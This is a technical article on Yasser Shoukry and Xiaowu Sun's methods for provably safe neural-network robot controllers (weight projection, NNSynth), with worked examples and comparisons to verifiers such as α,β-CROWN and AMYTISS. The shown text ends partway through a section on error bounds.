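# Yasser Shoukry and Xiaowu Sun's provably correct training of neural-network controllers

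## Neural-network controllers and the practice of checking them after training

Provably correct training is a way of building neural-network controllers, the programs that steer robots, drones and similar machines, so that the method of construction mathematically guarantees that they behave correctly. Xiaowu Sun and Yasser Shoukry, of the University of California, Irvine, published three systems of this kind in 2021 and 2022: a training procedure that projects the network's weights into a safe set; NNSynth, in which a network guides the search for a lookup-table controller; and a library of trained networks for tasks not known in advance. The more common practice is to train a network first and then try to prove that it behaves correctly. Sun and Shoukry had built a tool for doing this before they turned to provably correct training.

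Shoukry is a professor of electrical engineering and computer science who came to Irvine from the University of Maryland. Sun studied physics in Nanjing and Pittsburgh, worked with Shoukry at Maryland and Irvine, and earned a doctorate under him with the dissertation *Safe Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Systems* (2022).

### Controllers, models and specifications

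A controller is a rule that maps the measured state of a physical system to a control action. Take a small wheeled robot on a flat floor. Its state x consists of its position (p₁, p₂) and its heading θ, and its control action u consists of a forward speed v and a turn ω. A dynamics model gives the next state from the current state and the action:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)).

Each step of the robot model adds v cos θ to p₁, v sin θ to p₂ and ω to θ. Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025) used this model in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*. Their robot starts near (0, 1) and must reach a goal region around (7, 7) without touching obstacles at (2, 4) and (8, 2).

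A task that requires reaching a goal while avoiding obstacles is a reach-avoid specification. Sun and Shoukry (2021), in *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis*, split it into two requirements. The safety property is that the state never lies in an obstacle. The liveness property is that the state lies in the goal region at some step between 1 and a fixed limit T. A controller satisfies the specification only if both properties hold from every starting state in a given set. Test drives cannot establish this, because an engineer can try only finitely many of the infinitely many starting states.

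Sun and Shoukry consider only networks of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. When the pattern of which units are on and which are off is fixed, the whole network computes a single affine function, Kx + b, where K is a matrix and b a vector. The network therefore divides the state space into linear regions, one for each on/off pattern that can occur, and applies one affine function in each. The whole function is continuous, because a unit switches only where its sum is zero, so neighbouring pieces agree along their border. For instance, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) uses two units and has three linear regions. It is 0 up to x = 0, rises with slope 1 until x = 1, and stays at 1 after that. The difficulty is that a network with M units can have up to 2^M patterns.

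Proving something about infinitely many starting states requires computing with sets. The reachable set contains all the states the system can be in after one or more steps from a given set of states. In their tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) say that computing this set exactly is intractable in general when the dynamics are nonlinear and the controller is a neural network. The practical substitute is an over-approximation, a simpler set, often a box, that is certain to contain the true reachable set but may be larger. If the box doesn't touch any obstacle, the robot won't either, but a box that touches an obstacle doesn't show whether the robot would.

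A finite abstraction applies the same idea to the whole state space. It divides the space into finitely many cells and draws an arrow from one cell to another whenever the system might step from some state in the first to a state in the second. Extra arrows make the result more pessimistic but never false. If no chain of arrows leads from a starting cell to an obstacle cell, no trajectory of the model leads from one to the other.

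### Shoukry's case for proof

In UC Irvine's *Shoukry's Research on Safe Cyberphysical Systems Earns IEEE Early Career Award* (2021), Shoukry told a general audience that neural networks are "typically treated as black-box components" whose behaviour people find hard to interpret. They also act on physical machinery. The behaviour of a car or a drone depends on its mechanics as much as on its network, so an analysis has to cover both together. He pointed out that learning-based systems have failed in safety-critical situations and that people have died.

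Shoukry also argued from public trust. He cited unnamed polls in which more than 75% of Americans were too afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle and 64% were afraid to share the road with one. He said that rejection grows with every failure, and that these worries will become a lasting barrier to adoption if engineers do not deal with them in advance.

The US National Science Foundation paid for much of this work through a CAREER award, its grant for researchers early in their careers. The University of Maryland announced the award in *Shoukry Wins NSF CAREER Award* while he was still there. It ran from October 2019 to April 2024, and the 2021 paper with Sun acknowledges it. On the project's page, *CAREER*, Shoukry called the safety of AI-controlled physical systems "still an under-studied problem". One of the project's posters, *CAREER: Decision Procedures for High-assurance AI-controlled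 CPS*, mentions companies that went out of business citing safety and reliability concerns, and asks whether engineers can automate the design of provably correct networks. In another poster, Shoukry wrote that even a formally verified system may fail in practice because the model and the real system differ. This limitation applies to every proof in this field, because a proof is always about the model f, and whether f describes the robot has to be tested empirically.

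### Checking a finished network

To verify a controller after training, an engineer first trains the network by any effective method, such as imitating an expert driver or rewarding good runs, and then freezes its weights. The verifier takes a box of starting states and computes bounds on the actions the network can output over the whole box. It then applies the dynamics model to these states and actions to compute a new box guaranteed to contain every possible next state. If the new box overlaps an obstacle, the proof fails. Otherwise, the new box becomes the starting box for the next step, and the process repeats up to the limit T. To prove liveness as well, the verifier must show that one of these boxes lies entirely inside the goal region.

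A single step shows how the overestimate arises. Suppose the robot starts within 0.1 of (0, 1) in each coordinate, with its heading within 0.1 radians of the p₁ axis, and the verifier has found that the network's speed command lies between 0.4 and 0.5 throughout that box. Then v cos θ lies between 0.398 and 0.5, and p₁ after one step lies between 0.298 and 0.6, so the box has grown from 0.2 to 0.302 wide. Some of that growth may be real. But if the network slows the robot down as p₁ increases, the largest p₁ and the largest speed never occur together, and the true set is narrower than the box. Over dozens of steps, the excess can accumulate until the box is too large to be useful.

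The smallest example of the effect is the expression ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), which is 0 for every x. Interval arithmetic, the most naive bounding method, treats the two terms separately. For x in [0, 1], each term lies in [0, 1], so the method bounds the difference only to [−1, 1]. This bound is loose because the method does not account for the fact that both terms are the same number. Many units in a network depend on the same inputs, and the feedback loop between robot and controller adds more such dependence at every step.

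A failed check can therefore mean an unsafe network or merely a loose bound. Chaudhury and colleagues ran into the second case. They trained a simple affine controller for the wheeled robot, and in sampled runs it reached the goal and avoided both obstacles, yet the computed boxes overlapped an obstacle. Proving that controller safe would have required a more computationally intensive verifier. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, and the running time of every known method can grow exponentially with the size of the network. If the network is unsafe, no sound verifier will approve it, and the check doesn't repair it. Someone has to retrain it, with no guarantee that the new network will be safe.

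### The 2019 verifier

Sun, Khedr and Shoukry first described their own verifier in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (2018), and it appeared formally in 2019. Haitham Khedr was then a colleague at Maryland. Their robot moves in a plane among obstacles with straight edges and has linear dynamics, x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t). It senses its surroundings with a LiDAR scanner, which keeps a fixed heading and measures the distance to the nearest obstacle along each of N laser beams. A trained ReLU network turns the scan into a control action. The verifier has to find a set of starting states from which the robot will never hit anything, but it does not check liveness.

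The scan is the first difficulty for a proof, because a reading jumps when a beam moves from one obstacle to another. The verifier therefore divides the floor into regions within which each beam hits the same edge wherever the robot stands. It finds these regions by drawing lines from every obstacle corner, opposite to the beam directions, and cutting the floor along them. Within a region, the scan is an affine function of position, and the network is the only remaining part that is not affine.

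The verifier next builds a finite abstraction, whose cells combine these regions with boxes for the remaining state variables, such as velocity. It starts with an arrow between every pair of cells and deletes an arrow whenever it can prove the step impossible. To do this, it gives each ReLU a true-or-false variable for whether it is on. A logic solver proposes a pattern of these values, and a convex optimiser tests whether any state in the first cell could produce that pattern and land in the second. If none could, the optimiser returns a small set of contradictory constraints, which the logic solver uses to rule out many other patterns at once. After deleting these arrows, the verifier marks the obstacle cells as unsafe, then repeatedly marks any cell with an arrow into an unsafe cell until there are none left to mark. It returns the unmarked cells, and a theorem guarantees that every trajectory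 from them is safe, though they may not form the largest such set.

Sun reports run times on an ordinary 2.5 GHz processor. Dividing the floor was quick: with 298 beams and 12 obstacle corners it took 87 seconds and gave 142,487 regions. The network was the bottleneck. Before testing any arrows, the verifier collects contradictions for each region in a preparatory pass, and for a single region that pass took:

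| Hidden layers | Units in total | On/off patterns that can occur | Contradictions recorded | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 11 | 60 | 2.8 s |
| 1 | 102 | 68 | 364 | 43 s |
| 2 | 102 | 58 | 5,629 | 293 s |
| 3 | 62 | 45 | 72,051 | 3.5 hours |
| 1 | 702 | 1,722 | 6,521 | 2.4 hours |

The first row is encouraging because only 11 of about 4.3 billion conceivable patterns for 32 units can occur in that region. The preparation also speeds up the later test for arrows, which took 0.5 seconds on an 82-unit network with it and 50 seconds without it. For most larger networks, the test without preparation ran past its one-hour limit. But deeper networks take much longer to prepare. At the rate of the three-layer network, even the coarsest division of the floor that Sun timed, with 111 regions, would need something like sixteen days of preparation on one machine, and a network of 62 units is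 tiny. Sun also notes that the solver's rounding errors have not been analysed, so the theorem's guarantee does not quite extend to the program.

Other researchers met the same limit. *Case Study* (2019), which examined a model racing car with a neural-network controller, found that a full LiDAR scan of 1,081 rays, with a network able to process it, was far more than verifiers could handle at the time.

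### Verifiers since 2021

Against this background, Sun and Shoukry complained in 2021 that verifiers "only assess" a given controller and do not design or train a safe one. They listed their own 2019 tool among the examples. The complaint described those tools fairly, but it needs correcting for verification today, both on scale and on what verifiers are for.

The leading tool in the 2026 tutorial is α,β-CROWN, which computes guaranteed bounds on almost any function that a program can build from standard operations, including a network and a dynamics model joined in a loop. In the earlier example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) on [−1, 1] with a separate unit computing each term, interval arithmetic returns [−1, 1]. α,β-CROWN does better by bounding each ReLU between two straight lines, (x + 1)/2 above and αx below, where α can be any slope from 0 to 1. With α = 1/2, the difference must lie within ±1/2.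 If that is still too loose, the verifier splits the interval at zero. Both units then output 0 on the left half and x on the right, so the lines fit exactly and the difference is 0 on each half. On a graphics processor, α,β-CROWN can handle tens of thousands of such pieces at once.

According to Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* interview with Huan Zhang, one of the tool's developers, the size of networks that could be verified grew from a few hundred neurons to millions within about five years. The number of neurons alone does not show how many steps of a robot's motion a verifier can follow before the boxes grow too large.

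Verification failures have also become easier to interpret. The verifier first searches for a counterexample, a concrete state that violates the requirement, then tries a quick bound, and then splits the domain until it succeeds or runs out of time. The result is "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". A counterexample shows that the network is at fault, so only an "unknown" result still leaves the engineer unsure whether it is.

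The larger change is that verifiers are now used during training. Li and colleagues describe how to train a controller together with a certificate, a second function whose properties prove something about the controller. A common choice is a Lyapunov function V, which works like a measure of energy. It is zero at the target state, positive elsewhere, and falls by at least a fixed fraction at every step, so the system has to settle at the target. The bounds that α,β-CROWN computes are differentiable with respect to the network's weights, so training can improve the guaranteed worst case directly, box by box, and split the boxes where this is difficult. For a drone moving in two dimensions, this gave a model that was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples alone. Joint training of this kind predates Sun and Shoukry's work; the tutorial cites an example from 2019.

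Chaudhury and colleagues include the reachable sets in the training loss. At each iteration they compute the boxes over the whole run and penalise those that overlap obstacles, lie far from the goal or have a large volume. With a network of three small hidden layers, the wheeled robot reached its goal in 24 steps, and this time both the sampled paths and the boxes cleared the obstacles. The looseness of the boxes depends partly on the network, and training can reduce it. Two networks, one trained with a heavy volume penalty and one with a light one, drove the robot almost identically, but the first network's boxes were much tighter.

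A narrower version of the 2021 complaint still holds. A penalty in the loss function encourages a network to meet its specification but doesn't force it to, and Chaudhury and colleagues acknowledge that the trained network may still fail. Certified training has the same limit. Both methods provide a guarantee only if a final check succeeds, and neither ensures that it will.

Shoukry has also continued to work on checking networks after training. His student Wael Fatnassi wrote a dissertation on new verification methods, *Formal Verification of AI-Controlled Cyber-Physical Systems Using Polynomial Approximations*. A 2024 project poster, *CAREER: Decision Procedures for High-Assurance AI-controlled CPS*, is about whether some networks are quick to verify by design, and in particular whether another unit could replace the ReLU for that purpose. It reports verifying networks with millions of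 parameters in a few seconds. It also lists training networks with provable guarantees among the project's objectives.

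## Training with weight projection: safety by construction

In their 2021 method, Sun and Shoukry analyse safety before training instead of after it. They find which affine functions are safe in each part of the state space, then restrict the network to those functions. This works because a ReLU network applies some affine function Kx + b at every state. There are too many possible networks to analyse one by one, but if K and b have to stay within fixed bounds, every pair (K, b) lies in a bounded region, which a computer can divide into finitely many blocks and analyse one block at a time.

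### Finding the safe controller sets

The method uses two grids. One divides the state space into cells, and the other divides the space of parameters (K, b) into blocks, or controller sets. For each cell q and controller set P, a reachability tool over-approximates the states that the system can reach in one step:

Post(q, P) = {f(x, Kx + b) : x in q, (K, b) in P}.

The result covers every network whose affine pieces on q have their parameters in P, regardless of its size or training method. The finite abstraction has a transition, labelled P, from q to each cell that the over-approximation intersects.

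A one-dimensional example shows the procedure. The state x lies between 0 and 4, the dynamics are x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), and the obstacle is the interval [3, 4]. Three cells of width 1 lie in front of it. The constant b is between 0.5 and 0.6. The slope K is between −0.5 and −0.25 in controller set P₁, and between −0.25 and 0 in P₂. The next state is (1 + K)x + b, so its extremes come from the extreme values of x, K and b:

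| Cell | Next states under P₁ | Next states under P₂ | Safe controller sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | [0.5, 1.35] | [0.5, 1.6] | P₁ and P₂ |
| [1, 2] | [1.0, 2.1] | [1.25, 2.6] | P₁ and P₂ |
| [2, 3] | [1.5, 2.85] | [2.0, 3.6] | P₁ |

To fill in the last column, the algorithm works backwards from the obstacles, as the 2019 verifier did. That verifier marked a cell as unsafe if even one arrow led from it into an unsafe cell, because the network was already fixed. Here the designer can still choose the controller set, so the algorithm marks a cell as unsafe only if every controller set has an arrow from it into an unsafe cell. P₂ can drive the state from [2, 3] into the obstacle, but P₁ cannot, so the cell stays unmarked. Finally, the algorithm lists for each unmarked cell the controller sets whose arrows all lead to unmarked cells.

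The outcome depends heavily on how fine the grids are. If the engineer had used a single controller set, with K anywhere between −0.5 and 0, the next state from [2, 3] could be as high as 3.6, so that cell would be unsafe. From [1, 2] the next state could reach 2.6, which lies in that unsafe cell, so [1, 2] would be unsafe too. From [0, 1] it could reach 1.6, which would make [0, 1] unsafe as well. The method would find no safe cell for the same system.

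### Training and projecting the networks

Each safe cell gets its own small network and one controller set P* from its safe list. Any imitation or reinforcement learning algorithm can train the network. Sun and Shoukry steer the training towards P*, either by using only expert actions of the form Kx + b with (K, b) in P*, or by giving such actions a high reward. This makes a safe network more likely but does not ensure one, so they add weight projection, which does.

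Weight projection changes only the last layer. Write the network as W h(x) + d, where h(x) is the output of the hidden layers and W and d are the weights and constants of the last layer. The borders of the linear regions depend only on h, so they stay where they are when W and d change. Within one region h is a known affine function, so the region's K and b depend linearly on W and d. The requirement that (K, b) lie in P* on every region that touches the cell therefore becomes a list of linear inequalities. Among all the W and d that satisfy them, the projection looks for those that change the network's actions least. It does so by minimising the largest value, over the corners of the linear regions within the cell, of

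Σ |ΔWᵢⱼ| hⱼ(x) + Σ |Δdᵢ|,

which is an upper bound on how much the action can change anywhere in the cell. This is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly.

Suppose training produces the network −0.1·ReLU(x) + 0.55 for the cell [2, 3]. Its slope of −0.1 is outside P₁, and it sends x = 3 to 3.25, inside the obstacle. The projection changes the slope to −0.25, the nearest value that P₁ allows, and leaves the bias of 0.55 unchanged, so x = 3 now goes to 2.80.

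The action at x = 3 has changed by 0.45, which is more than necessary. Also raising the constant to 0.60 would have offset part of this change and limited the largest change in the cell to 0.40. The linear program does not produce this solution because its objective adds the sizes of the two changes (0.45 + 0.05) even though they have opposite signs. Minimising the true change instead is also a linear program, with some extra variables for each corner.

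The linear program may also have no solution, which is a more serious gap. The network W·ReLU(x − 2.5) + d has slope 0 between 2 and 2.5 whatever W is, so no change to its last layer can bring it into P₁. The theorems apply only after a projection succeeds, and in a case like this the engineer has to change the hidden layer.

The projection also requires a list of the network's linear regions. Sun notes in his dissertation that programs can compile this list in polynomial time for networks with one hidden layer, but perhaps not for networks in general. This matters little for small networks, since one with four hidden units has at most 16 on/off patterns.

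A switch then joins the networks into one controller. It multiplies each cell's network output by 1 if the state satisfies the inequalities that define the cell and by 0 otherwise, then adds up the results. On a border that two cells share, this would add two actions, so each border has to belong to only one cell. The joined controller is not a ReLU network, since the switch uses step functions and products, and its action can jump when the state crosses from one cell to the next.

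### Why safety follows

The proof is by induction. Suppose the state lies in a safe cell q at step t. The switch applies the network for q, whose output at that state equals Kx + b for some (K, b) in P*. The next state therefore lies in Post(q, P*), which touches only safe cells because P* is on the safe list of q. So the state is also in a safe cell at step t + 1, and therefore at every later step. This is the safety part of Theorem 10 in the 2021 paper.

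The result has no time limit T. Every step starts again from a whole cell, so the over-approximation error does not accumulate as it does in verification after training. The over-approximation can still make the algorithm reject safe cells and controller sets.

The guarantee covers only trajectories that start in a safe cell. It holds only at the sampling instants, so a robot could still hit a thin obstacle between two steps. It also requires the model f to be correct, or the engineer to know a bound on the model's error and include that bound in the reachable sets.

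The state must also stay inside the region that the grid covers, because the algorithm checks only which cells a reachable set touches. If b in the example could lie between −2 and −1.5, P₂ would send every state in [0, 1] to a point between −2 and −0.5. No cell exists there, so the algorithm would find no unsafe destination cell and would list the controller set as safe. Treating everything outside the grid as an obstacle prevents this error.

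### Why reaching the goal still needs a check

Arrows that show only possible moves can rule out collisions but can't prove arrival at the goal. For liveness, Sun and Shoukry therefore build a second graph backward from the goal. For each cell q′ and controller set P, they compute the states from which at least one (K, b) in P leads into q′. They use this graph to count the steps from each cell to the goal. For each safe controller set, they measure the volume of states in a cell that at least one (K, b) in the set can move closer to the goal. The set with the largest volume becomes P*.

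This is only a ranking, because the trained network may not use the (K, b) that makes progress. Suppose the goal in the example is the cell [1, 2]. Every state in [2, 3] can reach it in one step with K = −0.5 and b = 0.5, so P₁ gets the highest possible score. But the projected network, with K = −0.25 and b = 0.55, sends [2, 3] to [2.05, 2.80], and the state then settles at 2.2, so the robot stays safe but never reaches the goal.

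Theorem 10 therefore also requires, for liveness, that the trained network send every state in each cell to a cell closer to the goal. The projected network does not meet this condition. Checking the condition is much easier than verifying a complete run, since it involves one small network and one step at a time. If a cell fails, the engineer can retrain its network or try the next controller set on the list, without changing the networks that passed. In the example, a network with K = −0.5 and b = 0.5 on [2, 3] would meet the condition.

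The 2021 paper is inconsistent about this check. In the section on formal guarantees, Sun and Shoukry write that liveness "needs an extra step of formally verifying the resulting neural networks". In the conclusion, they claim rigorous guarantees of both safety and liveness and say the framework removes the need for "post-training formal verification", but this is true only of safety.

### Experiments

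Sun and Shoukry tested the method on a simulated wheeled robot in two workspaces. The network controlled only the robot's turning rate, so (K, b) had four entries, and they divided the space of possible (K, b) values into 160 controller sets. An optimisation-based controller served as the expert. Each cell's network had one hidden layer of four units, and they projected its weights once, at the end of training.

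| | Workspace 1 | Workspace 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | 552 | 904 |
| Cells listed as safe and reachable | 400 | 632 |
| Computing reachable sets | 53 s | 88 s |
| Building the graph | 82 s | 159 s |
| Collecting expert data | 367 s | 601 s |
| Training and projection | 463 s | 695 s |

The process took about 16 minutes for the first workspace and 26 for the second, on one processor core. In the runs that Sun and Shoukry show, the robot started close to obstacles or heading towards them, and it always avoided them and reached the goal. The theorem covers obstacle avoidance, but the evidence for reaching the goal comes from this sample of runs, since they do not report testing the liveness condition in each cell.

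Sun and Shoukry also trained three ordinary networks by imitation on the same data, the largest with three hidden layers of 128 units. For each network, they found starting states that led to a collision. The projected controllers stayed safe when started from the same states. So imitating a good expert with low training error did not make a network safe. The comparison does not show how often the ordinary networks failed, because Sun and Shoukry chose these starting states because the ordinary networks failed from them.

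The hardware test used PiCar, a small robotic car with a Raspberry Pi computer on board. Sun and Shoukry trained the networks with reinforcement learning and added a bounded disturbance to the car's model to allow for modelling error. The car drove several laps of a track without leaving it. The method also requires the controller to know the state accurately enough to pick the right cell, and a motion-capture system helped by measuring the car's position throughout.

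### The cost of the grid

Sun and Shoukry write that computing time grows linearly with the number of cells and of controller sets. Their measurements support this for controller sets but not for cells. When they doubled the cells in the first workspace from 552 to 1,104, the time to compute reachable sets doubled, but the time to build the graph rose from 82 to 333 seconds. In the second workspace, it rose from 159 to 635 seconds. Both graph-building times roughly quadrupled, as one would expect if the program compares every reachable set with every cell.

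The number of state variables matters more. To measure its effect, Sun and Shoukry used a simple linear system, x(t+1) = x(t) + Bu(t), with two control inputs:

| State variables | Cells | Reachable sets | Building the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69 | 0.6 s | 0.7 s |
| 4 | 276 | 2.7 s | 2.6 s |
| 6 | 1,104 | 11.7 s | 34.2 s |
| 8 | 4,416 | 57.1 s | 521 s |
| 10 | 17,664 | 258 s | 9,840 s |

Sun and Shoukry conclude that the method can handle a high-dimensional system in a reasonable time. The ten-variable case took under three hours, but it was an easy test. The number of cells only doubles with each added variable, so the grid has about two intervals per new dimension, whereas the wheeled robot needed eight for its heading alone. With eight intervals for each of the eight added variables, the grid would have more than a billion cells. Sun and Shoukry also kept the number of controller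 sets fixed. With ten state variables and two inputs, (K, b) has 22 entries, and halving the range of each would give about four million controller sets. Finally, the state of this system can move only in the two directions that B allows, so the control problem does not get harder as variables are added. For a nonlinear robot with ten state variables, the method as published in 2021 looks impractical.

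### Later networks with built-in constraints

Several later designs also build constraints into the network or its training, without a grid over the parameters. They differ in how much they guarantee.

In *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025) start from a planned path and compute a chain of sets around it. Every state in one set has an action that leads safely into the next. They then train a network to aim for the centre of the next set. They prove that the sets are correct, but state that they have no such proof for the network. They tested the network in 1,000 simulated runs from each of three starting regions, and all of them succeeded. From these results, a statistical method called conformal prediction gives 99.9% confidence that a new run, drawn in the same way, will also succeed. This is weaker than a proof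 for every starting state, but it covers reaching the goal as well as staying safe.

Other designs constrain the network's action directly. *HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024) adds a final layer that moves the output into an allowed set. Min and Azizan prove that the network can still approximate any function that respects the constraints. The basic version requires the allowed set to be convex. *ShardNet* (Chung and Kousik, 2026) extends the method to unions of convex polyhedra, using a second network to choose the polyhedron. The output satisfies the constraints no matter how badly either network is trained.

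Correcting the action can change the controller's behaviour much less than correcting the weights. In the one-dimensional example, a layer of this kind would leave the network −0.1·ReLU(x) + 0.55 unchanged for every x up to about 2.72, where its actions are already safe. At x = 3 it would change the action by 0.25 instead of 0.45, just enough to hold the state at the border. But ShardNet has to solve an optimisation problem whenever it corrects an action, while weight projection is finished before the robot moves.

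ShardNet also needs a safe set, meaning a set of states from which some action can always keep the system inside the set. Sun and Shoukry compute such a set with their grid, but Chung and Kousik have to assume one or learn it with another network. After training, they verify and repair that network instead of the controller, and they don't guarantee that the repair will succeed. They tested ShardNet on a double integrator, a system with only a position and a velocity. All 3,000 simulated runs with verified sets were safe, while 0.667% of runs with an unverified set broke the safety constraints.

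Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers*, describe the safe set with a control barrier function, a function h that is non-negative exactly on that set. Near the border, the action must not let h fall too fast, which gives linear inequalities on the action. If the network's action violates them, the final layer computes candidate corrections from a formula, discards those that break any constraint, and picks the nearest of the rest, so the robot doesn't have to run an optimisation solver. Zhao and colleagues prove in continuous time that the model's state never leaves the safe set, even between samples. They have tested the design only in simulation, including on a fixed-wing aircraft with seven state variables, which violated no constraints. The proof assumes that the control enters the dynamics linearly and that some allowed action always exists.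 It also assumes a valid barrier function, which someone has to find for each system.

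## NNSynth: a neural network that guides the search for a lookup-table controller

NNSynth produces a lookup-table controller. For each grid cell and time step, the table stores one control action, which the robot applies anywhere in the cell. The neural network only guides the search for the table, and the robot never runs the network. With weight projection, Sun and Shoukry had to alter a trained network until its actions were safe. In NNSynth, the network can make mistakes without undermining the guarantee, because the guarantee applies to the table.

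NNSynth also gives a different kind of guarantee. It handles systems whose next state is partly random, so it can guarantee success only with some probability. The method first appeared in a 2021 preprint, *NNSynth*, and then in a shorter conference version in December 2022. Both versions give the same benchmark figures.

### Random dynamics and the number of actions to try

Sun and Shoukry, in *NNSynth*, write the next state as a sum of two parts:

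x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)) + g(x(t), u(t)).

The engineer knows the nominal model f. The model error g covers whatever f leaves out, such as a slipping wheel. NNSynth learns g from data using Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that gives an estimate μ of the error and a variance σ² at every state and action. The variance is small near the data and larger far from them. NNSynth then treats the next state as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean f + μ and variance σ².

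The result is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probabilities of the next state from the current state and action alone. This model treats uncertainty about g as random noise. But g is a fixed function, so an estimate that is wrong at some spot is wrong in the same way whenever the robot returns there. The model instead draws a new error each time, and these errors partly cancel out. The three benchmarks do not show how much this matters, because they specify the noise in advance.

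NNSynth replaces this process with a finite one that it can compute with. It divides the state space into cells and calculates T(q′ | q, u), the probability of landing in cell q′ after applying action u at the centre of cell q. The older approach does this for every action on a second grid, which divides the action space. The robot benchmark has 1,600 cells and 441 actions, so the program has to process 705,600 pairs, each with its own list of probabilities, and refining either grid multiplies the number of pairs.

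### The search loop

The search begins with a network trained either to imitate an expert's recorded runs or to minimize a cost function through reinforcement learning. For the robot, Sun and Shoukry used 121 expert runs and a network with two hidden layers of ten units. They think expert runs can also convey how people want a machine to behave, which is hard to write as a formula.

NNSynth evaluates the network at the centre of each cell. Its candidate actions are the network's output and nearby actions, up to I steps of size δ in either direction for each control input. With two inputs and one step each way, this gives nine candidates. NNSynth computes transition probabilities only for these candidates.

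It then chooses among the candidates by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last time step H. Let V_t(q) be the highest probability of still reaching the goal safely from cell q at time t. At time H no steps remain, so V_H(q) = 0 for every cell outside the goal. For earlier times,

V_t(q) = max over candidates u of [ T(goal | q, u) + Σ T(q′ | q, u) V_{t+1}(q′) ],

where the sum runs over the cells that belong to neither the goal nor an obstacle. Landing in an obstacle or off the grid adds nothing to the total, so it counts as failure. The table stores the action that attains the maximum. For a pure safety task the goal term drops out and V_H is 1 in every safe cell.

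The best action can depend on how much time remains, so the table needs an entry for each time step, and the network takes the time as one of its inputs. Suppose there is a single free cell and two actions. The risky action reaches the goal with probability 0.6, hits an obstacle with probability 0.1 and otherwise stays in the cell. The safe action reaches the goal with probability 0.3 and otherwise stays. With one step left, the risky action is better, by 0.6 to 0.3. With two steps left, it is still better, since 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.78 and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72. With three steps left, the safe action is better, by 0.846 to 0.834.

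The same example shows the risk of a narrow search. If the network proposed the bold action and the cautious one was too far from it to be a candidate, NNSynth would miss a better table and report 0.834, the correct figure for the table it found.

Finally, NNSynth averages V₀ over all cells and compares the average with the required probability p plus an error margin. If the average is below this threshold, the program trains a network to imitate the table, improves that network with the expert data or reinforcement learning, and repeats the procedure. The network is needed because a table has no gradient for a learning algorithm to follow. After a set number of rounds, the program returns its latest table even if it misses the threshold. Sun and Shoukry say the closest earlier work is a similar loop that alternates between a network and short computer programs instead of tables.

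### The comparison with AMYTISS

NNSynth was compared with AMYTISS, a tool by Lavaei, Khaled and colleagues (2020) that builds the finite Markov decision process with every action on the grid and solves it by dynamic programming. All three benchmarks come from the AMYTISS paper. In the first, a robot has to reach a goal square and avoid an obstacle. In the second, a controller keeps five connected rooms at a comfortable temperature. In the third, traffic lights keep the number of cars on five stretches of road below a limit.

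| | Robot | Heating | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Time steps | 16 | 8 | 7 |
| Cells × actions | 705,600 | 3,429,216 | 125 million |
| NNSynth's probability of success | 96% | 95% | 80% |
| NNSynth's time | 49.0 s | 319.1 s | 367.7 s |
| AMYTISS's time | 108.4 s | 34,640 s | 23,100 s |
| Ratio of times | 2.2 | 108.6 | 62.8 |

NNSynth cut the time for the heating problem from more than nine hours to about five minutes. The problem has 441 actions per cell, so we would expect a saving of this size if NNSynth tried about four of them on average. The gain on the robot was much smaller. Training the network takes up a larger share of the time there, because the whole problem takes under two minutes.

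Sun and Shoukry ran both programs on one core of a laptop processor. This isolates the effect of the smaller search, but AMYTISS is built for parallel hardware. Its calculations for different pairs of cell and action are independent, so a graphics processor can do thousands at once. On an Nvidia V100, Lavaei and colleagues solved their own versions of the robot, heating and traffic problems in 0.3, 1.9 and 4.4 seconds. Their versions were easier in that they allowed fewer actions, 36 rather than Sun and Shoukry's 441 for heating and 4 rather than 10,000 for traffic. Even so, their traffic problem had 69 million pairs, more than half as many as Sun and Shoukry's. An engineer with a good graphics processor might therefore get a table in seconds without a neural network. NNSynth could also run in parallel, and trying fewer actions would still save work, but nobody has measured how much.

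AMYTISS's developers also warn readers to judge a problem by its number of pairs, not its dimension. The heating problem has five state variables but only six intervals for each, or 7,776 cells. It tests how a method handles many actions more than how it handles many dimensions. NNSynth does not reduce the number of cells.

The probabilities are harder to compare than the times. An exhaustive search finds the best table that its action grid allows, while NNSynth may miss it and so may trade some probability of success for speed. The conference version gives AMYTISS's probability only for the robot, where it was 93%, three points below NNSynth's. NNSynth can do better because its candidate actions surround the network's output and may lie between the points of the action grid. But the gap may also come from how the average was calculated. The obstacle covers 4% of the floor, and NNSynth never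 gives a cell inside it a value above zero. If the average includes those cells, as the published formula does, the highest possible score is 96%.

The published robot equation also seems to contain an error. As printed, it moves the robot at most one unit per step, apart from noise, so the robot could hardly get from the far corner to a goal 21 units away in 16 steps. AMYTISS's version multiplies the movement by ten, and Sun and Shoukry presumably did the same.

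Two further experiments in the preprint *NNSynth* test the parts of the method separately. In one, increasing the number of nearby actions searched from 4 to 100 raised the probability of success from 55% to 96%, so the network's own proposals were mediocre and much of the success came from the local search. In the other, five rounds of the loop reached 90%, while the same amount of training without the loop reached 54%. Passing through the table and back evidently improved the network more than training on the expert data alone.

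### How far the computed probability can be wrong

The dynamic program treats every state in a cell as if it were at the centre. The real system starts each step from wherever it is, so its probability of success differs from the computed one. Theorem 4.1 accounts for this with a bound from the survey by Lavaei, Soudjani and colleagues (2021), *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems*:

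|computed probability − true probability| ≤ λ·H·A·L.

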